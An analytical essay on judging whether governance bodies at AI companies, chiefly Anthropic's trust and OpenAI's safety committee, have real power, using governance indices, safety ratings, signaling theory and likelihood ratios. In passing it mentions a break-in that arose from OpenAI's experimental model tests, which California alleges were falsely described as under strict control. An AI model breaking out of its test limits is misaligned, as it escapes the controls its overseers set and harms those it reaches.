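OpenAI can be penalized under SB 53 for violating the newer document, which is the weaker of the two. OpenAI may not plan to break the older promises, since companies routinely write enforceable documents more cautiously and it has kept the older framework in force. But a law that punishes companies for breaking promises while letting them choose what to promise gives them a reason to promise cautiously. Skeptics can fairly conclude that lawmakers should set minimum powers for governance bodies, such as a binding right to delay a release, as well as requiring companies to describe the powers those bodies have.

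### Shareholder proposals

Stockholders of a listed company can also propose resolutions, such as a request for a report on how the board oversees AI. SEC Rule 14a-8 requires the company to include eligible proposals in its proxy statement. To qualify, a stockholder must have held $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one. Anyone who first bought Anthropic shares in the November 2026 offering therefore can't qualify until November 2027, which is probably too late for that year's annual meeting. Proposals that pass are usually only advisory.

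The SEC has recently made it easier for companies to keep stockholder proposals off the ballot. Companies used to ask SEC staff whether they could omit a proposal. For the season from October 2025 to September 2026, the staff stopped answering most of these requests, and a company could omit a proposal after stating that it had a reasonable basis. A stockholder who disagreed had to go to court or put pressure on the company. Atkins, the SEC's chairman, has also suggested that Delaware law may give stockholders no right to make nonbinding proposals. If courts accepted this view, stockholders could lose the ability to make such proposals at both Anthropic and a listed OpenAI.

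Proposals on AI have attracted real support but have not won majorities at the largest technology companies. In December 2024, a proposal for Microsoft to report on how it obtains data to train AI received about 36 percent of votes. Stockholders of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta rejected every outside proposal at the companies' 2025 meetings, including several about AI.

At companies controlled by their founders, vote totals understate outside shareholders' support for disclosure proposals. In 2024, the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Meta to report on the risk of misinformation from generative AI, and its proposal won about 17 percent of the vote. Zuckerberg had about 61 percent of the voting power. If he voted against the proposal, its supporters had 17 of the remaining 39 percentage points, or about 44 percent of the outside vote. Their share of the outside votes actually cast was probably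 higher, because many small shareholders don't vote.

If the founders oppose a proposal, it can win at most about 39 percent of the vote at Meta and 49 percent at Alphabet, even if every outside stockholder supports it. At Anthropic the limit is about 44.7 percent, based on the earlier estimate of the founders' combined votes. A campaign there could more usefully ask the company to publish the votes of outside stockholders separately. If 70 percent of them backed a proposal, it would officially fail with about 31 percent support, and employees, customers and the trustees would have good reason to want the outside stockholders' result as well.

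## Do governance ratings predict how companies behave?

Campaigners who want companies to publish their founding documents assume that the provisions in those documents affect conduct, while skeptics expect conduct to diverge from the provisions. AI companies are too few and too new to show who is right, but finance researchers have spent more than twenty years scoring the published provisions of ordinary listed companies and checking whether the scores correlate with later outcomes.

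### Counting provisions

Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2003), in *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices*, built the best known of these scores, the G-Index. They took 24 provisions found in company documents and state law, and gave a company one point for each that strengthened managers against stockholders. A high score means weak stockholder rights. Every provision counts equally, regardless of its importance.

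Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2009), in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, suspected that most of the 24 provisions made no difference and kept six. Four of them limit what a majority of stockholders can do: staggered boards, limits on amending the bylaws, and supermajority requirements for mergers and for charter amendments. The other two, poison pills and golden parachutes, prepare the company for a hostile takeover. The six make up the E-Index, where E stands for "entrenchment".

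The table scores an invented Delaware company, Larkfield Foods, on both.

| Feature of Larkfield | G-Index | E-Index |
|---|---|---|
| Poison pill (a plan to issue cheap shares to everyone except a hostile buyer) | 1 | 1 |
| Golden parachutes (payments to executives after a takeover) | 1 | 1 |
| Supermajority needed to approve a merger | 1 | 1 |
| Stockholders can neither call special meetings nor act by written consent | 2 | 0 |
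| Board can issue new preferred stock on terms it chooses | 1 | 0 |
| Limits on directors' liability, and the company pays their legal costs | 2 | 0 |
| Severance agreements for executives | 1 | 0 |
| No secret ballot, and no cumulative voting (which helps small holders elect a director) | 2 | 0 |
| Delaware's law slowing hostile takeovers | 1 | 0 |
| No staggered board, and no special limits on amending the charter or bylaws | 0 | 0 |
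| Total | 12 of 24 | 3 of 6 |

The average G-Index score was about 9, so Larkfield's stockholders have somewhat weaker rights than most. Neither total depends on whether Larkfield has a food safety committee, and the lack of one mattered at Blue Bell.

Gompers and colleagues scored about 1,500 large companies during the 1990s. A dollar invested in September 1990 in the companies with the strongest stockholder rights (5 points or fewer) would have grown to $7.07 by the end of 1999, compared with $3.39 in the companies with the weakest rights (14 points or more). After adjusting for the kinds of stock in each group, the gap in returns was 8.5 percent a year, which is very large by the standards of finance research. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell found a similar pattern for their six provisions and none for the other eighteen.

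The gap then closed. Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang (2013), in *Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns*, found no correlation between either index and stock returns from 2000 to 2008. They think investors learned from the 1990s, when companies with good scores kept reporting higher profits than investors expected. Once investors expected those profits, share prices already reflected them.

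If that is right, the scores could still be informative after trading on them stopped being profitable. Some evidence supports this, since companies with bad scores continued to have lower market values relative to their assets. An early version of the G-Index study, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2001), had found that this link grew stronger over the 1990s. But low market values could also lead to bad scores, since managers of a struggling company have more reason to adopt takeover defenses.

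A more basic problem was errors in the data. Gompers and colleagues had relied on a research firm, the Investor Responsibility Research Center, for summaries of companies' provisions. Frankenreiter, Hwang and colleagues (2021) went back to the charters for *Cleaning Corporate Governance*. Their collection covers about 3,000 companies over time and 16 kinds of governance rule in each state, according to ProMarket (2021). They found an error rate above 80 percent in the G-Index, and correcting the errors substantially weakened the link with returns.

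Coders don't have to be very careless to produce an error rate that high. If they misread each of 24 provisions 6.5 percent of the time, and the mistakes were independent, about 80 percent of companies would have at least one mistake in their score. The old summaries were especially unreliable about golden parachutes and supermajority requirements. Supermajority requirements are the kind of provision that determines who can override Anthropic's trust, so anyone scoring AI companies should work from the full agreements.

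### Ratings that investors pay for

Commercial raters use far more information than the academic indices do, much of it from proxy statements. *Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2010) tested four of these raters: RiskMetrics (which then owned the proxy adviser ISS), GovernanceMetrics International, The Corporate Library and Audit Integrity. The study took ratings issued in 2005 and followed the companies through 2007, according to IR Impact's *Rating the ratings* (2008). It checked outcomes including corrections to past accounts, stockholder lawsuits, profitability, market value and stock returns.

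The four ratings agreed only weakly with one another, so they were measuring either different things or the same thing badly. They also predicted little. The correlations the researchers did find were very small "and did not appear to be useful," Larcker said in Stanford GSB's *How Good Are Commercial Corporate Governance Ratings?*.

A real correlation between ratings and behavior can still be of little use for judging one company. Suppose that 4 percent of highly rated companies later have to correct their accounts, compared with 6 percent of poorly rated ones. With 3,000 companies in each group, a researcher could be confident that the difference was not due to chance. But an investor considering one highly rated company would learn only that its chance of having to correct its accounts was 4 percent instead of 6.

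*Rating the Ratings* also reports little or no relation between RiskMetrics' ratings and the firm's own voting advice to stockholders. This is limited evidence against the ratings, because voting advice concerns a particular proposal, and a poorly governed company can make a sensible one. Still, a client might have expected the firm to rely more on its own ratings. Gow advised the rating firms' clients, "Don't pay for this stuff," in Gwynne's *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance*.

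ISS has since replaced the rating in that study. Its current score, Governance QualityScore, ranks each company from 1 (lowest risk) to 10 against others in the same index or region, so a company with mediocre practices can score 1 if its peers are worse. Analysts answer many questions about the company's board, pay, stockholder rights and auditing, and ISS weights the answers differently in different markets. A company can check its data and ask for corrections.

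Companies can also use a published list of questions to see which answers to change. Some changes require almost no work, such as adopting a written policy that describes existing practice. An affiliate of ISS sells companies advice on their governance, which critics regard as a conflict of interest.

Other changes have larger consequences, such as giving up a staggered board, which makes a company easier to take over. Both academic indices count staggered boards against a company, and Anheuser-Busch, the brewer, gave its up shortly before a hostile bidder bought it in 2008. The Lipton Archive's *Corporate Governance Ratings Debunked* (2008), a memo by a lawyer known for defending companies against takeovers, presents this as a warning about following "best practices". But stockholders who received a high price for their shares may have thought the change served them well. The example is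 therefore poor evidence that the scores were wrong, though it does show that they measured how well governance served stockholders.

### Grading AI companies

The most prominent score for AI companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The index, now in its fourth edition, grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six categories. Seven outside experts assign the grades, though not every expert covers every category. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

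In the category called "Governance & Accountability", Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and the other four failed. The category has four indicators:

| Indicator | Evidence | If nothing is public |
|---|---|---|
| Company structure and mandate | Mostly company announcements and legal status | No set score; the experts judge |
| Openness of the whistleblowing policy | Published policies, with some survey answers | The lowest tier |
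| Quality of the whistleblowing policy | Published policies and survey answers, scored by the institute on 29 items | 0 for each item |
| Reporting culture and track record | Mostly news reports and court cases | No set score; the experts disagreed about how to treat it |

The experts decide how much each indicator counts, so a reader can't tell how much Anthropic's B depends on its trust. Three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing, which can alert a governance body to a problem but has little to do with whether the body could act on it.

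The structure indicator was also out of date. The entries for Anthropic and OpenAI came from 2025 editions, though the institute collected evidence until June 3, 2026. Anthropic's entry says the trust will eventually choose most of the board, but omits that the trust's directors had gained a majority in April and lost it in May. OpenAI's entry mentions the SSC, but omits its power to halt a release and the testimony Kolter gave about the two delays three weeks before the cut-off. The experts may have known all this, but the structure entries the institute gave them didn't include it.

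### How much the arithmetic decides

The whistleblowing scores are unusually detailed, so readers can check how much the ranking depends on the method. The institute scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items in five groups, averaged the items in each group and then averaged the groups. Anthropic scored 5.7, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4. Weighting every item equally instead gives Anthropic 170 points out of 290 and OpenAI 169.

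Anthropic's lead would also be easy to reverse. OpenAI scored 0 for lacking a formal right to appeal the outcome of an investigation. Adding that right to its policy might be a good reform, and it could raise OpenAI's average by 0.4 and put it ahead of Anthropic. But the score would rise as soon as OpenAI published the change, whether or not any employee ever won an appeal.

Averages also hide the items that matter most for a particular question. Anthropic has the highest average but scored 0 on the item for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, such as a direct line to the board's audit committee. OpenAI and Google scored 10. For anyone asking whether a governance body would hear about misconduct by the chief executive, this item matters more than most of the other 28 combined.

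A 0 can mean that a protection is missing or that nobody outside the company knows about it. Only Meta scored any points in the group of items on measuring and auditing the whistleblowing system, and all of them were for staff training. If Anthropic has everything in that group but never disclosed it, its average should be about 7.7. On the same assumption, OpenAI's average would rise from 5.4 to 7.4. The two companies' possible ranges overlap almost completely, so the scores show which has disclosed slightly more, but not which has the better system.

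Scoring silence as 0 gives companies a reason to answer, which may be worth some inaccuracy. But it also gives weight to answers that outsiders can't check. Google has no public whistleblowing policy covering these concerns, and much of its score comes from what it told the institute. It still scored higher than OpenAI, whose policy is public.

The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. California disputes that assumption in OpenAI's case. In its lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, the state accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims, including falsely assuring the public that its experimental tests were under strict control, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

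That attack is the closest thing to a test of the index so far. Axios reported the grades on July 7, the day OpenAI restarted the tests that led to the break-in. The institute had just ranked OpenAI first for assessing risks, with a C+. The grade measured how thoroughly OpenAI tested its models, not how safely it ran the tests, but a reader could easily have taken it as reassurance.

The written comments were a better guide than the grade. The Future of Life Institute had advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using models internally before broad internal use. The institute did not predict a break-in, but its advice drew attention to unreleased models, where the failure occurred.

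One incident can't validate or discredit an index, and nine companies are too few to make a statistical test very useful. A ranking of nine would need a correlation of about 0.7 with some measure of later conduct for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The commercial raters' correlations were far lower.

### Other scores and the report card

Some of the index's best evidence about authority is in its safety frameworks category, which is separate from governance. That category uses indicators from SaferAI, a nonprofit that also publishes its own ratings of these frameworks. One indicator, "risk governance", covers who is responsible for a risk and whether anyone independent oversees them. In their comments on the category, the experts point out that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group. The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt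 a deployment without the executives' agreement. Campaigners would want these facts but can't learn them from the governance grade.

Stanford researchers score companies on how much they disclose about their models, and are strict about vague answers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a 0 for disclosing how it acquires training data, although the company had said the data came from public information, partners, users and its own staff. That answer was true of almost any developer, so readers learned very little from it. The same rule would suit governance disclosures. A statement such as "the committee provides oversight" should score 0 unless it includes a date or a decision.

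The *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the restructuring, is based on its publishers' own judgment of public documents, trial evidence and news reports. They did not survey the company or use a panel of outside experts. The publisher is probably EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups. The report card refers to a May 2026 letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as its publishers' own, and Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes such a letter, which asks Bonta to revisit the deal with OpenAI. If the coalition did publish the report card, the graders had already concluded that the deal was inadequate.

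Their evidence may still be right, and much of it is specific. The report card notes, for example, that Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, is also chief executive of Sierra, which OpenAI counts among its "Frontier Partners". A governance score based on board independence might miss that connection. But some of the verdicts go further than the facts support. The summary on safety says that OpenAI has dissolved four internal safety systems since the restructuring, while the details below it describe four teams dissolved over roughly two years. Two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, closed in 2024, before the restructuring, and OpenAI disputes that it disbanded a third, the Preparedness team.

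According to the report card, OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. The report card describes Christiano's appointment as "just barely" meeting the California Attorney General's deadline, although Christiano joined about six weeks early. Not For Private Gain's September scorecard is more useful because it rates each commitment separately, so readers who disagree with one rating can change it and keep the rest.

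Lévesque compares each company's structure with its conduct instead of using a composite score. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all promise to benefit humanity in similar words, so points for having a mission would not distinguish them. Lévesque concludes, in the words of the study's announcement, *Coming Soon* (2026), that such structures "cannot withstand financial pressure". That is a strong conclusion to draw from three companies, one of which is part of Google. The method still suits so small a group better than a ranking would, because Lévesque must say what a company did when its mission and its revenue conflicted.

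### Why an unusual structure is easily misread

Gompers and colleagues excluded companies with more than one class of common stock because stockholders' rights in those companies are so different. Anthropic has five classes, so it would have been excluded. Even if the findings on returns were solid, they would not be evidence about a company like it.

Applying the index anyway produces odd results. Suppose Larkfield's owners want to protect a public mission, so they create a trust that elects most of the directors, require the board to weigh the public's interests, and stagger the board so that a hostile buyer can't replace it quickly. The G-Index has no item for the trust. The new duty would probably add a point, because the index counts rules that let directors consider people other than stockholders when judging a takeover. The staggered board adds another. With both points, Larkfield's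 score rises from 12 to 14, which puts it in the group with the weakest stockholder rights.

The index would be working as intended, since Larkfield's stockholders have lost power. Ertimur and Patrick (2018), in *Investor Driven Governance*, point out that the G-Index and E-Index measure only stockholder protection. Their own index is broader but is still based on what large investors want. None of these scores shows whether power taken from stockholders has gone to an independent trust or to the chief executive.

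A score based on stockholder rights would presumably mark Anthropic down twice, once for the trust's Class T share and once for the founders' Class F share. But Class T is meant to restrain the leaders whom Class F protects, so the score would count two features that may one day conflict as the same defect.

AI safety scores risk the opposite mistake, because an expert comparing companies could easily give credit for an unusual governance structure before asking who can cancel it. For example, the Future of Life Institute's entries for Anthropic and OpenAI both include the phrase "uncommon governance structure", while its full entry for Meta is "For-profit company".

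### What to count, and what to keep apart

Campaigners who want to compare companies could publish a profile of each governance body, containing only facts that two people reading the same documents would record the same way. For example, a profile could say that a trust elects four of seven directors, but not that the trust is influential. Errors in the G-Index lasted for years while researchers reused the same summaries, so two readers should code each document separately and publish any disagreements.

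Each entry should have a date and distinguish "no", "not disclosed" and "the company says so, but no document confirms it". Entries also need updating after events, because an April 2026 profile of Anthropic's trust would have been wrong by June.

The answers about formal power, overrides, information and past use should stay separate, because strength in one can't make up for the lack of another. Suppose someone had scored OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2022, giving it 10 for formal power, 10 for security against removal by investors and 2 for information. Its average would have been 7.3, even though its directors learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If a campaign must have one headline number, the lowest score would mislead people less than the average. Here it would have been 2, with a note that nobody had yet seen the board use its power against resistance.

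## Which signals of authority are hard to fake

Readers can judge how strongly a piece of evidence supports a governance body's authority by asking how likely that evidence would be if the body had no power. For example, a profile of the body might list twelve meetings and one delayed model. The meetings are weak evidence because any company can hold them. The delay is strong evidence if almost no company with a powerless committee would have accepted it, but weak evidence if it was an easy way to look careful.

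### What words alone can convey

When Bernanke joined the trust, Anthropic described it as an independent body that "works to hold Anthropic to its mission". That may well be true, but a company with a powerless trust could have published the same sentence just as easily. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the audience can't check it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that the more a speaker wants to mislead an audience, the less the audience can learn from such statements.

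The invented trusts from earlier have strengths from 0 to 100, all equally likely. Suppose a company wants readers to think its trust is 10 points stronger than it is. If readers believed exact figures, the company would add 10 to the true one, so readers have no reason to believe them. The company can credibly tell them only whether the strength is above or below 30. Readers who hear "below 30" will guess 15, the middle of that range, and readers who hear "above 30" will guess 65. A company at exactly 30 wants them to guess 40, which is 25 points from both guesses, so it gains nothing by lying. Companies further from 30 on either side do better by telling the truth. But if the company wants to exaggerate by 25 points or more, readers can't learn anything even from this rough statement. They also learn nothing from a company that wants its trust to look as strong as possible, whatever its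 true strength.

Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that people may be able to believe an unverified statement made in public when they could not believe it in private, because an exaggeration that pleases one audience can put off another. An AI company that sells shares has two such audiences, because campaigners want its governing trust to be strong and many investors would presumably prefer it to be weak. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that holders of its public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes, which few companies would tell buyers if it were false.

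### When a cost makes a claim believable

In 1973, Michael Spence used education to explain how an expensive action can prove what words cannot. Suppose employers would pay able people $100,000 more than others but can't tell who is able. A year of study costs an able person the equivalent of $25,000 in effort and anyone else $50,000. Three years of study is then worthwhile for able people, at $75,000, but not for the others, at $150,000. Employers can therefore trust a three-year degree as a sign of ability, even if the courses teach nothing useful. They can't trust a one-year certificate, because even the others would put in $50,000 of effort to earn $100,000 more.

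An expensive signal is hard to fake only if it costs more than a faker would be willing to pay. A famous law firm might charge a trust $5 million a year, but a company with a powerless trust could afford that fee as easily as any other company.

Delays work slightly differently from degrees as signals, because six weeks without a new model cost a company about the same whether or not its committee is powerful. A powerful committee can impose that loss, but if the committee is powerless, management has to choose it. Suppose a new model would earn $100 million a week, and management thinks looking well governed is worth $250 million. Management could profitably stage any delay shorter than two and a half weeks, but a six-week delay would lose the company $350 million overall. If the company were about to sell shares or bid for a large government contract, looking well governed might be worth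 billions, and even a six-week delay would be weak evidence of the committee's power.

### The test as a ratio

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the governance body is powerful, divided by the chance of seeing it if the body is powerless. A body is "powerful" here if it would get its way on a serious safety decision even if management objected. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is useless, and evidence with a ratio below 1 is evidence that the body is powerless.

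The table applies this to a committee that a reader thinks has a 25 percent chance of being powerful. All the numbers are invented.

| What happened in one year | Chance if powerful | Chance if powerless | Ratio | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee met twelve times | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 27% |
| The committee delayed a flagship release by six weeks against management's written objection | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 87% |
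| No such delay happened | 90% | 99.5% | 0.9 | 23% |

Each figure in the last column is the starting estimate converted to odds, multiplied by the ratio, and converted back to a percentage. A 25 percent chance is odds of 1 to 3. The delay has a ratio of 20, so the odds become 20 to 3, which is 20 chances in 23, or 87 percent.

A powerful committee was far more likely to hold the meetings than to cause the delay, but the meetings barely change the estimate because a powerless committee would probably have held them too. The result depends most on the 0.5 percent chance that a powerless committee would produce such a delay, which is also the hardest figure to estimate. If that chance were 2 percent, the ratio would be 5 and the estimate would be about 63 percent.

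A company that wants to look well governed will write an inspiring charter, recruit famous trustees and schedule regular meetings all for the same reason, so after the first such fact, the others add very little evidence. Ten independent facts with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each would multiply to about 2.6 and raise the estimate from 25 to 46 percent, but ten facts that share a motive would raise it much less.

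### The signals ranked

The table ranks the signals as evidence of practical authority, from hardest to easiest to fake. A ranking for formal authority would put filings and override thresholds first, because they can establish what a body may legally do.

| Signal | Cost of faking it | How a company could stage or distort it | What would corroborate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long delay of a major product over management's objection | Weeks of lost revenue, and customers who may not return | Delay a model that was late anyway and write an objection for show | Messages from before the decision; proof that no customer had early access |
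| Removal of a director or executive whom management wanted to keep | The loss of an ally, who may speak out | Remove someone who was already leaving, or appoint an equally friendly successor | The removed person's own account; whether the decision still stands months later |
| Resignation with published reasons (usually a sign of weakness) | The member's seat and their relations with the company | Staging is unlikely; the company might persuade the member to leave quietly | The company's reply; accounts from other members |
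| Sworn testimony | Risk of a perjury charge and of contradiction by documents | Give answers that are true but vague or incomplete | Records from the same case; a witness for the other side |
| Filings that carry liability | Lawsuits and fines if a material statement is false | Use hedged wording, or describe intentions instead of facts | The contracts themselves; an outside attestation |
| Public criticism that management cannot veto | Embarrassment, and a precedent for more | Tolerate mild criticism of minor matters | A written right to publish; a change that followed the criticism |
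| High override threshold | Real loss of control, if management's allies can't reach it | Set a high figure that insiders can reach together | A list of who holds the votes, and any side agreements |
| Own counsel and budget | Small for a large company | Suggest a friendly law firm, or set a budget that nobody spends | Spending figures; a case where the lawyers opposed the company |
| Eminent members | Fees and some persuasion | Choose busy people and tell them little | Hours worked; requests for information; reasons for leaving |
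| Meeting counts | A few hours of members' time | Hold short meetings with no decisions | Agendas, the papers supplied and the length of each meeting |
| Mission language in a charter | A lawyer's fee | Use broad words that nobody can enforce | A clause that names who can sue |

Eminent members are a weaker signal of authority than some people think. A former chairman of the Federal Reserve does have a reputation to lose if the trust turns out to be a sham, but this makes his membership reassuring only if he would find out. Theranos, a blood-testing company, had two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, on its board, but its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, held nearly all the votes. The company collapsed after journalists and regulators exposed its unreliable tests.

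Members can also leave for reasons that reveal nothing about a body's power, as two of Anthropic's five original trustees had by the end of April 2024. Jason Matheny wanted to avoid conflicts with his work at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Paul Christiano took a government job. Eminent members may also lack the right expertise. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Bernanke's appointment perhaps warrants a ratio of 1.1, the same as the twelve meetings.

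Evidence near the top of the table can still mislead for a short time. The day after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, a reader applying this test would have rated the board as very powerful, but Altman was back within a week. Readers should treat any dramatic decision as provisional until its opponents have had time to respond.

An expensive signal can also be evidence of something other than authority. Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which is fairly good evidence about their motives if they do it. But as Lichtenberg points out, the Class F share would let a founder keep a say over the controlling vote even after giving away 98 percent of their shares. Fulfilling the pledge would not take away the founders' control, so it is almost no evidence about whether the trust could overrule them.

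### Hard cases

A strong committee may rarely need to act, so it seems fair that one year without a contested delay lowers the estimate in the example only from 25 to 23 percent. Ten such years would lower it to 11 percent if each year were independent evidence, but they probably aren't. If managers anticipate the committee's objections, as at Company B in the earlier example, every year will be quiet for the same reason.

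A body might also show its power by refusing a deal. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter in an Associated Press report. Even if its directors distrusted Elon Musk, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to stockholders because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. A public benefit corporation's board has more freedom to say no. If a trust's directors turned down an offer like that over the founders' objections, it would be about as convincing as a long delay.

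A company could also stage a minor delay. At $100 million a week, a three-day delay costs about $43 million, well below the $250 million that management in the earlier example would pay to look well governed. Companies with powerless committees could afford several of these, so a three-day delay should get a likelihood ratio close to 1 unless other evidence supports it.

Commercial motives are harder to rule out, because the delay itself is real. Suppose 40 percent of major releases slip for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips, and companies present a quarter of those delays as safety decisions. A company with a powerless committee would then announce a "safety delay" for 10 percent of its releases. A powerful committee might add genuine delays to another 10 percent, bringing the total to about 20 percent. The ratio is only 2, and the reader moves from 25 to 40 percent. The ratio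 is 20 in the first example because management objected in writing, and managers seldom object to a delay they want. They could fake an objection, but they would have to keep their real views out of every email that a court or an examiner might later read.

A company that chooses which decisions to publish can mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose two committees have each reviewed 40 models. The powerful committee delays 10 percent of the models it reviews on average, while the powerless one delays 2 percent, and only when management happens to agree.

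| What a reader learns | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The reader picked one review at random, and it led to a delay | 5 |
| The company can point to at least one delay | 1.8 |
| A complete log shows four delays | 29 |
| A complete log shows one delay | 0.18 |

The second ratio is low because a powerless committee would have at least one delay to show 55 percent of the time. The fourth is the most striking. A true story about one delayed model is weak evidence of power when the company tells it alone, but with the other 39 reviews beside it, it becomes evidence of weakness. (This assumes that managers don't fix every problem before the committee's review.)

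### Committing to a complete record in advance

Medical research had a similar problem. Drug companies in the United States had to register trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if they planned to use them to win approval, so the agency knew about the failures too. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials positive, or 51 percent, but 94 percent of the published trials looked positive. Researchers had left many failures unpublished and presented others as successes, so even a doctor who carefully read every published paper would have been badly misled.

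The remedy for selective disclosure is to commit to publishing before anyone knows the results. Registering clinical trials let people count the ones whose results were missing, and a governance body could get much the same benefit from a few rules adopted in advance. It could fix its reporting dates so that the company can't wait for a month that makes it look good. It could also number every matter it takes up and promise to list them all publicly, even if some entries say only "withheld".

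Some entries have to stay secret for a while, but the committee can still show later that nobody has rewritten them. On the day the committee delayed Heron 3, the invented model from earlier, its secretary could have run the entry through SHA-256, a standard public formula that turns any text into a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing a single comma would produce a completely different fingerprint. The committee would publish only the fingerprint at first. After the release it would publish the entry, and anyone could run the formula again to confirm that the text was the same. The secretary should add a long random string to each entry before computing the fingerprint, because otherwise outsiders could guess a short text like "Heron 3: delayed" and check whether its fingerprint matched.

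Sealing has two weaknesses. First, a company could seal one entry that says "approved" and another that says "delayed", then reveal whichever suits it. To prevent this, the committee can include the previous entry's fingerprint in each new entry and promise to open every seal by a fixed date, so that readers can see if any stay closed. Second, a company can seal a false entry, and a matter that never reaches the committee leaves no fingerprint. Detecting either would still require a list of launches and an examiner's checks.

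Keeping a sealed log takes little effort, and a fingerprint reveals nothing about an entry until the committee opens it. A company therefore has fewer good reasons to refuse a sealed log than to refuse immediate publication, and readers can fairly infer more if it does refuse.

### What some known facts are worth

The ratios below are rough judgments about real events, and others could reasonably choose different ones. Each starts from the same 25 percent and concerns practical authority.

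**Kolter's testimony about two delays** warrants a likelihood ratio of about 2, which raises a reader's estimate to 40 percent. It is nearly conclusive evidence that the SSC can get a model delayed when nobody objects. But a powerless committee could also have won two easy delays in 20 months, and *Not For Private Gain* reports that Kolter said there had been no pushback. If dates and documents showed that one delay was long and that management had opposed it in writing, the ratio could approach 20.

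**OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra** was probably far more expensive, yet it tells us less about the SSC's power. It is good evidence that somebody at OpenAI will give up revenue for safety or security, but no published account shows that the SSC made the decision. Management had strong reasons of its own to be careful two months after the Hugging Face break-in. The same applies to OpenAI's decision in August to pause some training and testing as the original Astra neared the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI then restarted its largest training run, and the company released Astra in early September. Together, these decisions might have a likelihood ratio of 1.2, enough to raise the estimate to 29 percent. A dated order from the SSC would change that estimate completely.

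Anthropic's registration statement for its share sale is much better evidence of formal authority than of practical authority. According to its cover, the SEC has not passed judgment on its accuracy, so its credibility comes mostly from the threat of lawsuits and the attached contracts. Readers can check the trust agreement to verify the statement that the trust generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors. But a plaintiff would struggle to disprove the statement that the trust "is intended to operate as an independent body", because it describes an intention.

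Anthropic also has a motive to describe the trust as powerful because, according to the Reuters report at KSL, the trust's power over the board qualifies the company for Nasdaq's "controlled company" exemptions. So after reading the filing, readers should be nearly certain that the trust has the right to elect a majority of the board, but should put the chance that it would prevail in a serious dispute with the founders at only about 30 percent.

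The empty board seat that loops pointed out, vacant for about five months by October, counts slightly against the trust. A trust that had to wait for a candidate management liked would be more likely to leave such a gap, though a careful trust might also take months to find the right director before a share sale. A likelihood ratio of 0.7 would lower the estimate to 19 percent. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both hold seats that the trust fills, which counts slightly in its favor. If that committee held up a major model over the founders' objections, and Anthropic published the dates, that would be much stronger evidence than anything now public about the trust.
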